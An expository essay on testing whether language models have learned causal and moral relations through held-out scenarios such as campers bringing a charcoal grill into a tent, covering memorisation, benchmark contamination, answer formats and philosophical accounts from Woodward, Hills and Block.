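# Testing whether a language model has learned causes and norms by asking about new scenarios

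## The test and the two kinds of question it asks

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Testers can examine what it has learned by describing a held-out scenario, a situation deliberately kept out of its training data, and asking why something happened or what someone should do. A model that has only stored sentences will have none to reuse, but one that has learned how things depend on one another may still work out the answer.

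"Why" questions are about causal relations. One thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. "Should" questions are about normative relations, in which what someone should do depends on the facts of the case. Studying the two together makes sense because most answers about what to do depend on beliefs about causes.

### How a model learns from text, and why it may simply remember

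In training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. This probability is written P(wₜ₊₁ | c, w₁, …, wₜ), where wₜ₊₁ is the next token, c is some context, such as a question, and w₁, …, wₜ are the tokens so far. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.

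OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is a language model whose complete training data is open to inspection. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts that data at about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of it is used in pre-training, when the model learns only to predict text. A much smaller post-training stage, with 1.7 million documents, then trains the model to answer questions, using sample answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

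Pre-training measures only whether a model's prediction was right. Suppose a text says that a generator in a closed garage gives off carbon monoxide. A model can predict "carbon monoxide" because it has stored the phrase or because it has learned something about burning fuel in closed spaces, and a correct prediction doesn't show which.

Recall of this kind is easy to observe. Liu and colleagues built a search tool that finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found that clause in training documents. It also found a line of arithmetic from the model's correct solution to a mathematics competition problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. A model also does not memorise everything in its training data.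 *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) says that memorisation depends on the size of the model and how often the text recurs. The same paper reports memory tests in which models had to reconstruct well-known causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. Exact reproduction is evidence of memory, since reasoning cannot produce a word-for-word copy of real-world data.

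Some researchers think that next-token prediction itself tilts models towards recall. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the order of words in a sentence need not follow the order of causes in the world, so learning which words follow which does not by itself teach a model what causes what. But a model may still learn causes from text, because the same relation appears in many different wordings, and Chi and colleagues allow that a model may get the causes right by meeting enough of them. Finding out whether a given model has done so takes experiments, preferably with questions whose answers it has not already read.

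### A grill in a tent

Suppose the training text says that a petrol generator running in a closed garage fills it with carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without smell, and that nobody must run one there. The tester has removed everything about grills in tents. (Warnings about exactly this are common on the web, so a real tester would need control over the training data.) The held-out scenario goes like this. On a cold night some campers finish cooking on a charcoal grill, carry it into their tent while the coals still glow, zip the door shut and go to sleep. Then come two questions:

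- Why did the campers wake with headaches?
- What should Ana, one of the campers, do when she sees the others carrying the grill in?

Charcoal and petrol both give off carbon monoxide as they burn, and a closed tent traps the gas much as a closed garage does. The tent scenario shares hardly any words with the training text, but it has the same relation between burning fuel, a closed space and bad air.

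The tester also asks about a second version, in which the campers carry an electric lamp into the tent and everything else stays the same. The lamp burns nothing, so Ana has no gas to worry about and no need to step in. A model that predicts danger whenever someone takes a device into a closed space will get the grill right and the lamp wrong.

One sentence about generators fits both a narrow rule, "petrol engines are dangerous in garages", and a broad one, "anything that burns is dangerous in a closed space". To apply the broad rule to the tent, the model must also know from elsewhere that charcoal burns. A model could therefore fail the question about the tent because it doesn't know this, which the tester can check by asking about charcoal separately.

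The question about Ana requires a norm as well as the causal belief that the grill will poison the sleepers. The norm might be that one should stop friends from coming to serious harm when a word would be enough. A model with the norm but not the belief may tell Ana to help carry the grill because her friends are cold, while a model with the belief but not the norm may tell her to leave them alone because it's their tent. Both answers are wrong, and a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which part was missing, which is one reason to ask about the headaches as well. If the model explains the headaches correctly but doesn't tell Ana to stop her friends, it probably either lacks the norm or failed to use its causal belief when answering the question about Ana.

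A correct verdict (the answer without its reasons) can also mislead. A model might tell Ana to stop the others because the tent could catch fire. That worry is sensible and the verdict is correct, but the answer doesn't show whether the model knows about carbon monoxide.

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a large test around this combination of facts and values. In one of their examples, taking a penny lying on the street is usually acceptable, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. They also cite the philosopher David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, and conclude that it isn't obvious in advance whether training on text should teach a model much about what ought to be.

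### From right answers to a learned relation

The reasoning behind the test has three steps, and each leans on a notion that needs work of its own.

1. The model answers questions about held-out scenarios well. "Well" presupposes an answer key, the standard for marking answers. Chemistry supplies one for the headaches. For Ana, somebody has to decide which actions count as acceptable.
2. Neither recall nor a shortcut explains the good answers. Recall is a threat wherever there is contamination, meaning that the test questions or close relatives of them sit in the training data. A shortcut is a surface feature of a question that predicts the right answer without the relation under test.
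3. So the model has learned the relation. This depends on what it means to have internalised a relation, roughly that the relation guides the model's answers across new cases, and on how much right answers can prove.

Psychologists who study animals learned long ago to be careful about inferring a real ability from good answers. In the 1900s a horse named Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems, but he was getting the answers from his owner's unconscious cues. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the story as a warning for AI research and adds a modern example. Image-recognition networks can match or beat people at naming common objects, yet their accuracy collapses on pictures altered in ways that people can't see.

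In practice, testers can only make the rival explanations less likely. *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about given passages, discards every question that models can answer without the passage, because the answer must then come from somewhere else. *METER* acknowledges that some contamination may still remain, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

A model that fails on the tent doesn't necessarily lack the relation. It may have misread the story, missed a fact about charcoal or misunderstood the form of the question.

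### Answer formats and what they hide

Multiple choice is the simplest format to mark. For the headaches, a tester might offer carbon monoxide from the grill, cold night air, loud music and too much sun. But the options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where ten options put blind guessing at 10%. It reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a commonsense test whose makers had selected its questions to avoid such problems. A model that does see the question may not use these clues, so the figures show what a model could score from the options alone.

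Yes-or-no questions leave even more to luck. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of correctly answering "Should Ana let them bring the grill in?", and a model that says "no" to anything odd will do well until it is asked about something odd but acceptable, like the lamp. To reduce the effect of guessing, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped related questions in part of their test and gave credit only if the model answered the whole group correctly. Guessing then succeeds about 6% of the time for a group of four (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Even with grouping, yes-or-no answers don't show the model's reasons.

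Chi and colleagues used questions with four options, of which one to four may be right. There are fifteen possible answers, so guessing rarely works. The four models they tested did poorly when they had to name exactly the right set. When only wrong choices were penalized, and not missed ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored roughly 75% and Claude 3 Opus roughly 85%. The models' errors were mostly missed true causes, and they seldom chose false ones. Single-answer multiple choice would not have shown this difference.

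Free-text answers are closest to how people use these systems, but they are the hardest to mark. If a question has one correct answer, a second model can compare the response with it. Chandak and colleagues tested this method on hard mathematics problems, where software could check the responses exactly. They measured agreement between the model's marks and the software's on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

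| Way of marking | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Large model judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| The same large model, given the correct answer | 0.98 |
| Much smaller model, given the correct answer | 0.97 |

Most of the scoring errors under multiple choice gave the model credit for problems it could not solve when it had to write the answer itself. The format also changed which models scored higher.

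"Carbon monoxide from the grill" works well as a reference answer. Ana's case has several acceptable answers, because she could warn the others, take the grill back out or refuse to let anyone sleep until it is gone. For questions like this, testers use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and mark each point separately. A rubric for Ana might require that the answer recognise the danger from the fumes, have her act before anyone falls asleep, and get the grill out of the tent. A judge model, a language model that marks another model's answers, often does the marking. Liu and colleagues give a small example from a related task. They wrote a rubric for scoring how relevant a document was to a model's answer, from 0 to 3, and gave it to a human expert and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two sets of scores were fairly well correlated (a rank correlation of 0.73), with GPT-4o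 slightly stricter. They used the judge model to tune a search tool, and this level of agreement is good enough for that. It is less reassuring if the judge model has the same blind spot as the model under test, or if a long answer can earn points by warning about everything.

### Early tests

These designs have a history, and much of it consists of tests that programs beat sooner than anyone had expected.

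In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A typical item says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and asks what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two sentences differ by only a word or two, any clue in the words they share favors the wrong answer for one of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the results from near chance at a 2016 competition to 90% accuracy in late 2019. Levesque had hoped that success would require common sense, but Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that it did not. Word associations alone were enough to answer 37 of the 273 standard sentences. The cognitive scientist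 Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 2011 that engineers would find a way to pass the test without solving the problem of understanding.

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), released in 2011, has 1,000 questions about everyday causes and effects. For example, if a man loses his balance on a ladder, does he fall off it or climb up it? People scored 99%. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) reports that early systems, which mostly counted how often words occur near each other, scored between 59% and 65%. It suggests that a successful system might have to treat each premise as a new state of the world and imagine what could lead to it or follow from it.

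Scores rose, but partly because models could use clues in the answer options. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, hid the premise from a trained model, and it still scored 59.6%, where chance is 50%. BERT, a Google model of that period, scored 83.9% on the questions that such a model could answer without the premise and 71.9% on the rest. The researchers then wrote a mirrored partner for each training question, with a new premise that made the wrong option right. After training on these pairs, BERT scored close to 75% on both groups, so it had learned something about the task once the clues stopped working.

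By 2024, COPA was nearly solved. Chi and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on it, but 75.8% and 69.2% on two sets of causal questions drawn from news articles published after the model's training data ended. They interpreted the drop as a sign that the models had been relying on memory. Part of the drop is surely because the new questions are harder. On a sample from the more difficult set, 17 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, scored between 70% and 100%.

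ETHICS, a 2020 dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the early landmark for normative questions. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. The best model of the time averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test questions and 47.9% on a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove accidental clues. Those models are now six years old, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The gap between the two sets is the more lasting result, since it shows how much accidental clues can inflate scores on a normative test.

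Hobbhahn and Lieberum found a similar weakness in causal questions in a small experiment on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same year. They described a blue ball hitting a red one, the red one hitting a green one, and the green one falling into a hole, then asked which ball started the chain. Swapping the first two sentences doesn't change the answer, but it changed GPT-3's accuracy a lot when the prompt contained no worked examples. When the worked examples used one order and the question used the other, accuracy across their tasks fell by about 20 percentage points. They ran no statistical tests, and they expected later models to answer such questions based on the content.

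## What it means to have internalised a relation

Whether GPT-3 "knew" how colliding balls behave depends on what "knowing" means. People use "internalised" in at least five senses, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another.

### Five senses of the word

Suppose again that the training text covers the generator in the garage and the tester asks about the grill in the tent.

1. The model recites the statement. Given "a petrol generator in a closed garage gives off", it continues with "carbon monoxide". It may still answer yes when someone asks whether the generator is safe to run there, because the question lacks the words that set off the stored phrase.
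2. It accepts the statement and answers the question about the generator correctly. It may still predict that the campers will sleep well, having tied the danger to engines and garages.
3. It applies the relation, predicting headaches with the grill and none with the lamp. It may still blame the cold night for the headaches, since a rule like "grills indoors make people ill" gives the right predictions and leaves out the gas.
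4. It explains with the relation, tracing the headaches to gas from the coals. But when someone asks it to plan a warm night's camping, it may write "bring the grill inside", because the request never raises the question of air.
5. It acts on the relation. The plan keeps the grill outside, and the model brings up the danger though nobody asked.

For a language model, acting means what it writes or does while carrying out a task, such as planning a trip or controlling the heating in a caravan. The five don't have to come in a strict order. A model could keep the grill outside in every plan because all the camping guides in its training data do, yet be unable to explain why. With norms, a model can recite that people should look out for their friends, agree when asked, and still tell Ana to help carry the grill.

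Testers who control a model's training material can measure these gaps directly. Otherwise, they have to rely on new cases, which mainly test whether the model can apply and explain a relation. Two philosophical accounts help clarify what those cases should test.

### Woodward: what would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows that an outcome was to be expected and also lets us answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

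The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the later version of the account. Let C and E be variables, meaning properties that can take at least two values. C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change the value of E or its probability distribution. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E, if at all, only by way of C. To explain why E has the value e, one then needs three things:

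- a true causal generalisation, E = f(C);
- the actual value, C = c, from which E = e follows;
- correct answers from the same generalisation about how E would change if C took other values.

The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. If a man takes birth-control pills and doesn't get pregnant, the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

Woodward's conditions are about explanations, whoever gives them, but a tester can turn them into a demand on a model. Describe a case, then describe versions in which someone has changed one fact, and count the model as successful only if its answers follow f throughout. With glowing coals in the closed tent, the campers wake with headaches. If the coals went cold the day before, they don't. If the tent is green instead of blue, they still do. (A half-open door would make a poor question, because gas can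 build up behind one and the tester would need to know how much.)

It also matters which changes the tester picks. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give an odd example based on Galileo's law of free fall, h = at², which relates the height of a drop to the time it takes. They add a term to one side:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = at²

At each of the heights h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the formula gives the right time. It is wrong at the heights in between. Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a stopped watch that is right twice a day, and conclude that it explains nothing. They suggest that an explanatory generalisation should hold for every change within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

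A model that had memorised a few dozen accidents would behave much like this formula. It would answer correctly about those accidents but make mistakes on similar ones, so a tester learns more from close variations of a case than from various famous cases.

Hitchcock and Woodward also allow explanations to be deeper or shallower. Suppose a plant's height depends on a simple sum of water and fertiliser over a modest range, but the sum fails if the plant gets a whole season's water on the last day. They still count the sum as a shallow explanation, and expect a theory of how plants grow to hold over a wider range. A model might likewise be reliable about stoves and grills but fail on a car idling with its exhaust pipe buried in snow. It seems fair to credit it with the relation only over the range where it is reliable.

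### Hills: understanding why one should

For normative questions the closest counterpart comes from the philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*. Let p be a moral statement and q the reason it is true. In the tent, p is "Ana should stop the others" and q is "the coals would poison them". Someone who understands why p believes p, believes that q is the reason for it, and can do six things when conditions are suitable:

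1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in one's own words;
3. conclude p, or probably p, when given q;
4. conclude p′, or probably p′, when given q′, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not identical;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

A similar case might be a frozen lake where the ice is too thin to carry Ben's neighbour (q′), so Ben should call the neighbour back (p′). To test the fourth ability, the tester describes the ice and asks what Ben should do. To test the sixth, the tester says that Ben should call the neighbour back and asks why, in a story with only one good reason for doing so. A model that had stored a discussion of the tent could show the other four abilities on the tent alone, but the fourth and sixth need a case it hasn't seen.

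Hills also discusses Peter, the philosopher Karen Jones's example of someone who has the words but lacks the ability to apply them well. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism and racism. He recognises flagrant cases and can sometimes see a subtler one when others explain it, but he is bad at identifying new cases that aren't flagrant. Hills thinks that telling someone like Peter moral truths doesn't usually fix this, because understanding is a set of abilities that people acquire through practice. It is not obvious whether training on text is more like being told or more like practice. The training text contains many verdicts without explanations, but the model also has to predict how thousands of different stories turn out and what their tellers think of them.

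*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it leaves out the importance of first-person experience. Written scenarios can't supply that experience or test for it. But someone who can tell right from wrong should also get new cases right, so the fourth ability is reasonable to test on either view.

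Hills distinguishes right action from action for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but on her account the act has no moral worth. Similarly, a model's correct verdicts don't show whether it gave them for the right reasons. This distinction is roughly the one between moral performance and moral competence.

### A machine that looks everything up

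Both tests are about behaviour, and there is a well-known argument that no behaviour is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass a one-hour typed conversation test. A large team of programmers writes down all of the finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

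Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The table would also pass the tests drawn from Woodward and Hills, because it has entries for the tent with the grill, the tent with the lamp and Ben on the ice, each with a good explanation. By any purely behavioural definition, it has therefore internalised every relation tested.

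One reply is that behaviour matters even in this case. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. The more common reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself calculates how many conversations it would have to cover, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against such tests, and its author has written a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass one.

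Block answers that his target was a claim about what intelligence is. If an unintelligent machine with perfect behaviour is even logically possible, then intelligence can't simply be a capacity for good behaviour. That seems right, but a tester is examining a real model of known size, and the number of possible scenarios does count against its being a lookup table. A story about campers with twenty details, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ versions, about 22 million times the number of tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. If the model does well on versions drawn at random, it cannot have done so by storing them all.

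A model might still have reached the right answers with rough rules. Block points out that a machine only has to do as well as most people, who misread things and get bored. He suggests that "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" could do this, where the trees are branching tables of stored conversation. The tricks came from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searched for keywords in a fixed order of priority. If someone wrote that their father was afraid of everybody, "father" had priority over "everybody", so the program replied with a question about what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

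This rejoinder is the one that matters for language models. Most of those 10²⁰ camping stories differ only in details that don't affect the answer, such as who is carrying the grill and what they had for dinner. Two crude rules, "a device running in a closed space means gas" and "if a friend is in danger, speak up", would give the right answer in a large share of them. A model with a good stock of rules could therefore do well despite the number of possible stories. A story with an electric lamp would expose its reliance on these rules, because the lamp can run in a closed space without producing gas, but a tester who draws stories at random may rarely come across one.

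A rule that holds across enough cases is no longer a trick. For example, "Anything that burns in a closed space can poison whoever is breathing there" is close to being the relation itself. The difference between a trick and the relation is probably one of degree, depending on how wide a range of cases the rule covers. Block suggests that human minds may not escape the explosion of possibilities either, and may only put it off for long enough to get by. If so, a model's failure on a sufficiently strange story doesn't by itself show that it lacks what people have.

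Block's argument rules out defining understanding by behaviour, but a tester can still define a more modest property that way, as long as nobody later treats that property as understanding. How far correct answers constrain what happens inside a machine is partly a mathematical question.

### Whether text alone can teach causes

An older doubt is whether a language model could have even the modest property. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: what tends to go with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. A theorem about this hierarchy shows that observations cannot settle questions on the upper two levels without added causal assumptions. A model that learns only from text would therefore seem to be limited to the first level.

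*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) suggests that reading statements about causes provides a loophole. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth drives both. In a toy version of the paper's example, three fair coins determine each country's characteristics. The first stands for wealth. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the first and second coins come up heads, and it has many laureates if the first and third do. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating countries do. If a government forced its citizens to eat a lot of chocolate, the country's chance of having many laureates would still be a quarter, because chocolate has no effect on laureates in this example. Someone with only the statistics couldn't tell whether that chance would be a quarter or a half, but someone who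 had read that wealth drives both could work out that it would be a quarter.

Text is full of sentences that state causal facts, so these facts are part of what a language model observes. Zečević and colleagues give the example that one can work out that altitude affects temperature from measurements taken on mountains, or read it in Wikipedia, and they reserve "understanding" for the first. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They therefore call such models "causal parrots". They acknowledge that they can't prove the conjecture, since a proof would require finding the text behind each answer.

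The experiments by Zečević and colleagues are now dated. GPT-3 correctly answered 61% of 36 questions about everyday physics, and GPT-4 answered 92%. On chains of the form "A causes B, B causes C, does A cause C?", with up to ten variables, GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 100%. Zečević and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might have seen these questions, because an earlier version of the paper was online when OpenAI trained it. The result of a smaller test is harder to reconcile with their conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, whose effects it can hardly have read about. Six questions are very few, and the premises were in the prompt, so the model only had to link them. But linking them takes a rule that works for any names, which the model could not get just by reciting stored facts.

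In the main reply, published the same year, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that learning passively is different from learning from observational data. A paper that reports an experiment contains the results of interventions, and those results are still more than correlations for a reader who didn't run the experiment.

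One formal argument concerns a learner that watches an expert work on a system of variables with unknown causal links. The expert first sets each variable in turn and sees what changes, then uses what it has found to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so the learner can copy it on a system it has never seen. Doing so gives the learner all the information it needs to find the links, which it could then, in principle, use as the expert would.

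Lampinen and colleagues tested this in practice by training an agent to imitate such an expert on systems of five variables, A to E. In the training data D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent found this link by experimenting and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They gave it puzzles in which the reward depended on an object's colour, shape or texture, and it was not told which. The prompt showed four worked examples covering two of the three features. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations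 or reasoning.

This result refutes the claim that passive learning can never lead to causal knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about the tent scenario. Lampinen and colleagues' agent had to intervene during the test, and in a follow-up experiment watching was not enough. A model that reads about the campers cannot put out the coals to see what happens, so it must already have learned the relation in training. The systems were also small, and Lampinen and colleagues selected the worked examples for Chinchilla by how well those examples performed.

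Later work has focused more on what a model learns about causes from text, and how, than on whether text can teach causes at all. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), models trained on written demonstrations of causal rules, using chains of three to six variables, could apply the rules to chains of seven to fifteen and to branching networks. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) argues that nothing in the design of GPT models prevents them from learning which tokens are independent of which others given the rest, and that under certain assumptions a causal structure follows from those independences. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that small GPT-2-type models trained from scratch can continue a story under a changed premise. The stories were artificial sequences, not natural language, so this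 is evidence about the architecture more than about any chatbot.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) accepts much of the parrot story but draws a more favourable conclusion. It argues that models absorb the way scientists write about causes, and that this way of writing tracks real causes because the scientists understood them. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that ordinary training data covers questions whose premises match the facts, but a model with the full causal relation would also have to answer correctly under every altered premise. To do that, the model must notice that the premise has changed and reason consistently from the new one. The paper proposes that a model that does both has internalised the causal structure "at least behaviorally".

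The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) gives the most direct answer to the old doubt in *Words as Difference Makers*. He argues that language models learn by something close to the method of difference, in which one varies the circumstances one at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. In his view, neither Pearl's methods nor the other standard framework for causal inference describes what they do. Training data contains an enormous number of passages that differ from one another by a few words, and only some of those differences affect what comes next. From enough such passages, a model could learn that replacing charcoal with a lamp changes how the night ends, but changing the tent from blue to green doesn't.

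This argument from how training works assumes that the structure of the text matches the structure of the world, which is true only if the training text is suitable. Writers mention whatever seems worth telling, rather than choosing what to vary as an experimenter would. Few people write about taking a lamp into a tent when nothing happened. The text will therefore have the largest gaps in uneventful cases, which a tester needs for comparison. Text can teach causes, but the parrots paper rightly warns that a correct answer may come from a sentence somebody else wrote. To find out which explains a model's answers about a particular relation, a tester has to change the facts and look at the new answers.

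### A working definition

A model has internalised a relation over some range of scenarios if its answers to new cases change when, and only when, facts that matter to the relation change.

A fact is relevant if changing it would change what the relation predicts or requires. Sensitivity means switching to the correct new answer when a relevant fact changes. Invariance means keeping the same answer when only irrelevant details change. For example, replacing the charcoal with burning wood leaves the danger unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. A model that predicts danger in every tent has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that revises its answer whenever any detail changes lacks invariance.

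The definition comes closest to the third of the five senses, applying. A model can meet it and still give a poor explanation or fail to account for the fumes when planning a trip, so explanation and planning need separate tests. Block's table also meets the definition. Internalisation comes in degrees, because a model may follow the relation in nearly all cases or only in most, and over a wide or narrow range of scenarios.

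For Ana, the facts that matter include whether the coals are still glowing and whether she is in a position to speak up, but not the colour of her jacket. If the people in the tent are strangers who have already told her to mind her own business, some people would say that this changes what she should do, and others that it changes nothing when lives are at stake. A tester has to settle that question before deciding whether a model that changed its answer was responding to a relevant fact.

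## How new a held-out scenario must be

A model shows that it has internalised a relation by answering new cases, and burning charcoal in a tent isn't a new case for most models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, has had a page called *Carbon Monoxide Intoxication* online since at least 1998. Its rule against running petrol engines in garages is followed immediately by one against burning charcoal in a tent. The agency's *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Deaths Associated with Camping* (1999) reports that six campers died in Georgia in one month, in two incidents, after people took a propane stove and a charcoal grill into tents for warmth.

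A tester who can't remove all such text from the training data must change the story enough to make it new.

### Six ways for a scenario to be new

Suppose the model has read the whole tent story, including the headaches and the advice that Ana should stop the others. The table shows six ways to change the story.

| What is new | A version of the tent story | What a good answer makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
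| Wording | Some hikers bring a barbecue that is still hot under the canvas and do up the zip. | The model needs the original sentences. |
| Names and objects | Ravi's cousins burn wood in a brazier inside a parked van. | It has tied the danger to the words "charcoal" and "tent". |
| Combination of known facts | The grill stays outside, beside the intake of a fan that blows air into the tent. | It has found one stored story and reused the ending. |
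| Causal or moral structure | A gas alarm would have woken the campers, but Ben took out the battery. Or one camper is dangerously cold, and the grill is the only source of heat. | It follows a fixed pattern, such as "fire, closed space, gas" or "friend in danger, speak up". |
| Field of life | For a year, Ana replaces the water that evaporates from her fish tank with tap water, and the fish fall ill. | It has learned only about fumes, and not about things that build up because they can't get out. |
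| Role | The model runs the campsite's safety system, and a camper tells it to silence the gas alarm for the night. | It advises others well but chooses badly itself. |

New wording and new names are easy to produce, but a model that uses the crude rule "fire indoors means gas" will still answer correctly when only those change. The scenario with the fan is harder for such a model because the fire is outdoors.

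New combinations are easy to tell from new objects when the scenarios are strings of letters. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model is trained on A P P L. The string P A L P has the same letters in a new order, while A P P Y contains a new letter. With stories, the tester also has to ask which facts the model has already had to combine. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models trained on invented biographies of people with friends and enemies. Extra training text that combined facts made the models better at unseen questions, but only about people who appeared in that text. A question can therefore be new even though the model has practised combining facts about the same person.

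The missing battery changes the causal structure because Ben does harm by removing something that would have prevented it, rather than by adding gas. A structure can also be new because it is longer or more complex than any in the training data. One part of *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics test, trains models on problems up to a certain complexity and then tests them on harder ones that need the same method.

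The fish tank resembles the tent because evaporating water leaves its minerals behind, so they build up in the tank. But people who keep fish write about this too. Even when a field is new for the relation, the model has usually read about that field already, so it may answer the fish tank question from what it has read about aquariums.

Most moral tests ask the model to judge other people's choices. *ABHBench* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by having the model make choices in the first person, drawing on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In a case from *MoReBench* (2025), the best students at a chess academy have come to depend on an AI system's suggestions, and the system must decide whether to give fewer. In a scenario from *Follow the Norm* (2026), an AI assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction from a partner. The model must choose an action rather than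 say whether the secrecy is wrong. A model might condemn the secrecy when asked and still choose to keep quiet. These are all simulations, so they don't establish what the model would do in real use.

Test scenarios differ from the training data by degrees, so the common division into those that resemble it and those that don't is too coarse. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. A network that has learned from forks with three and five tines has a fair chance of recognizing one with four and will quite likely fail on two or six. A wooden two-tined fork seen from below through a transparent table is even further from what it has learned. The post also separates changes that matter to the category from changes that don't, such as the lighting. Moving the campers to a sealed hut on Mars would change nearly every word of the story but still leave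 a fire in a closed space, while moving the grill next to the fan changes one detail and makes the crude rule fail. How different a scenario sounds is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to answer without having learned the relation.

### Contamination and its controls

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions, including paraphrased or translated versions, get into training data. Web crawlers pick up the test files themselves, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems with their solutions, and developers train models on similar questions, sometimes deliberately to raise scores.

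Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of Olmo 3 for such paraphrases. They covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, and counted any item that posed the same task as a test question or supplied the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test questions, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these matches.

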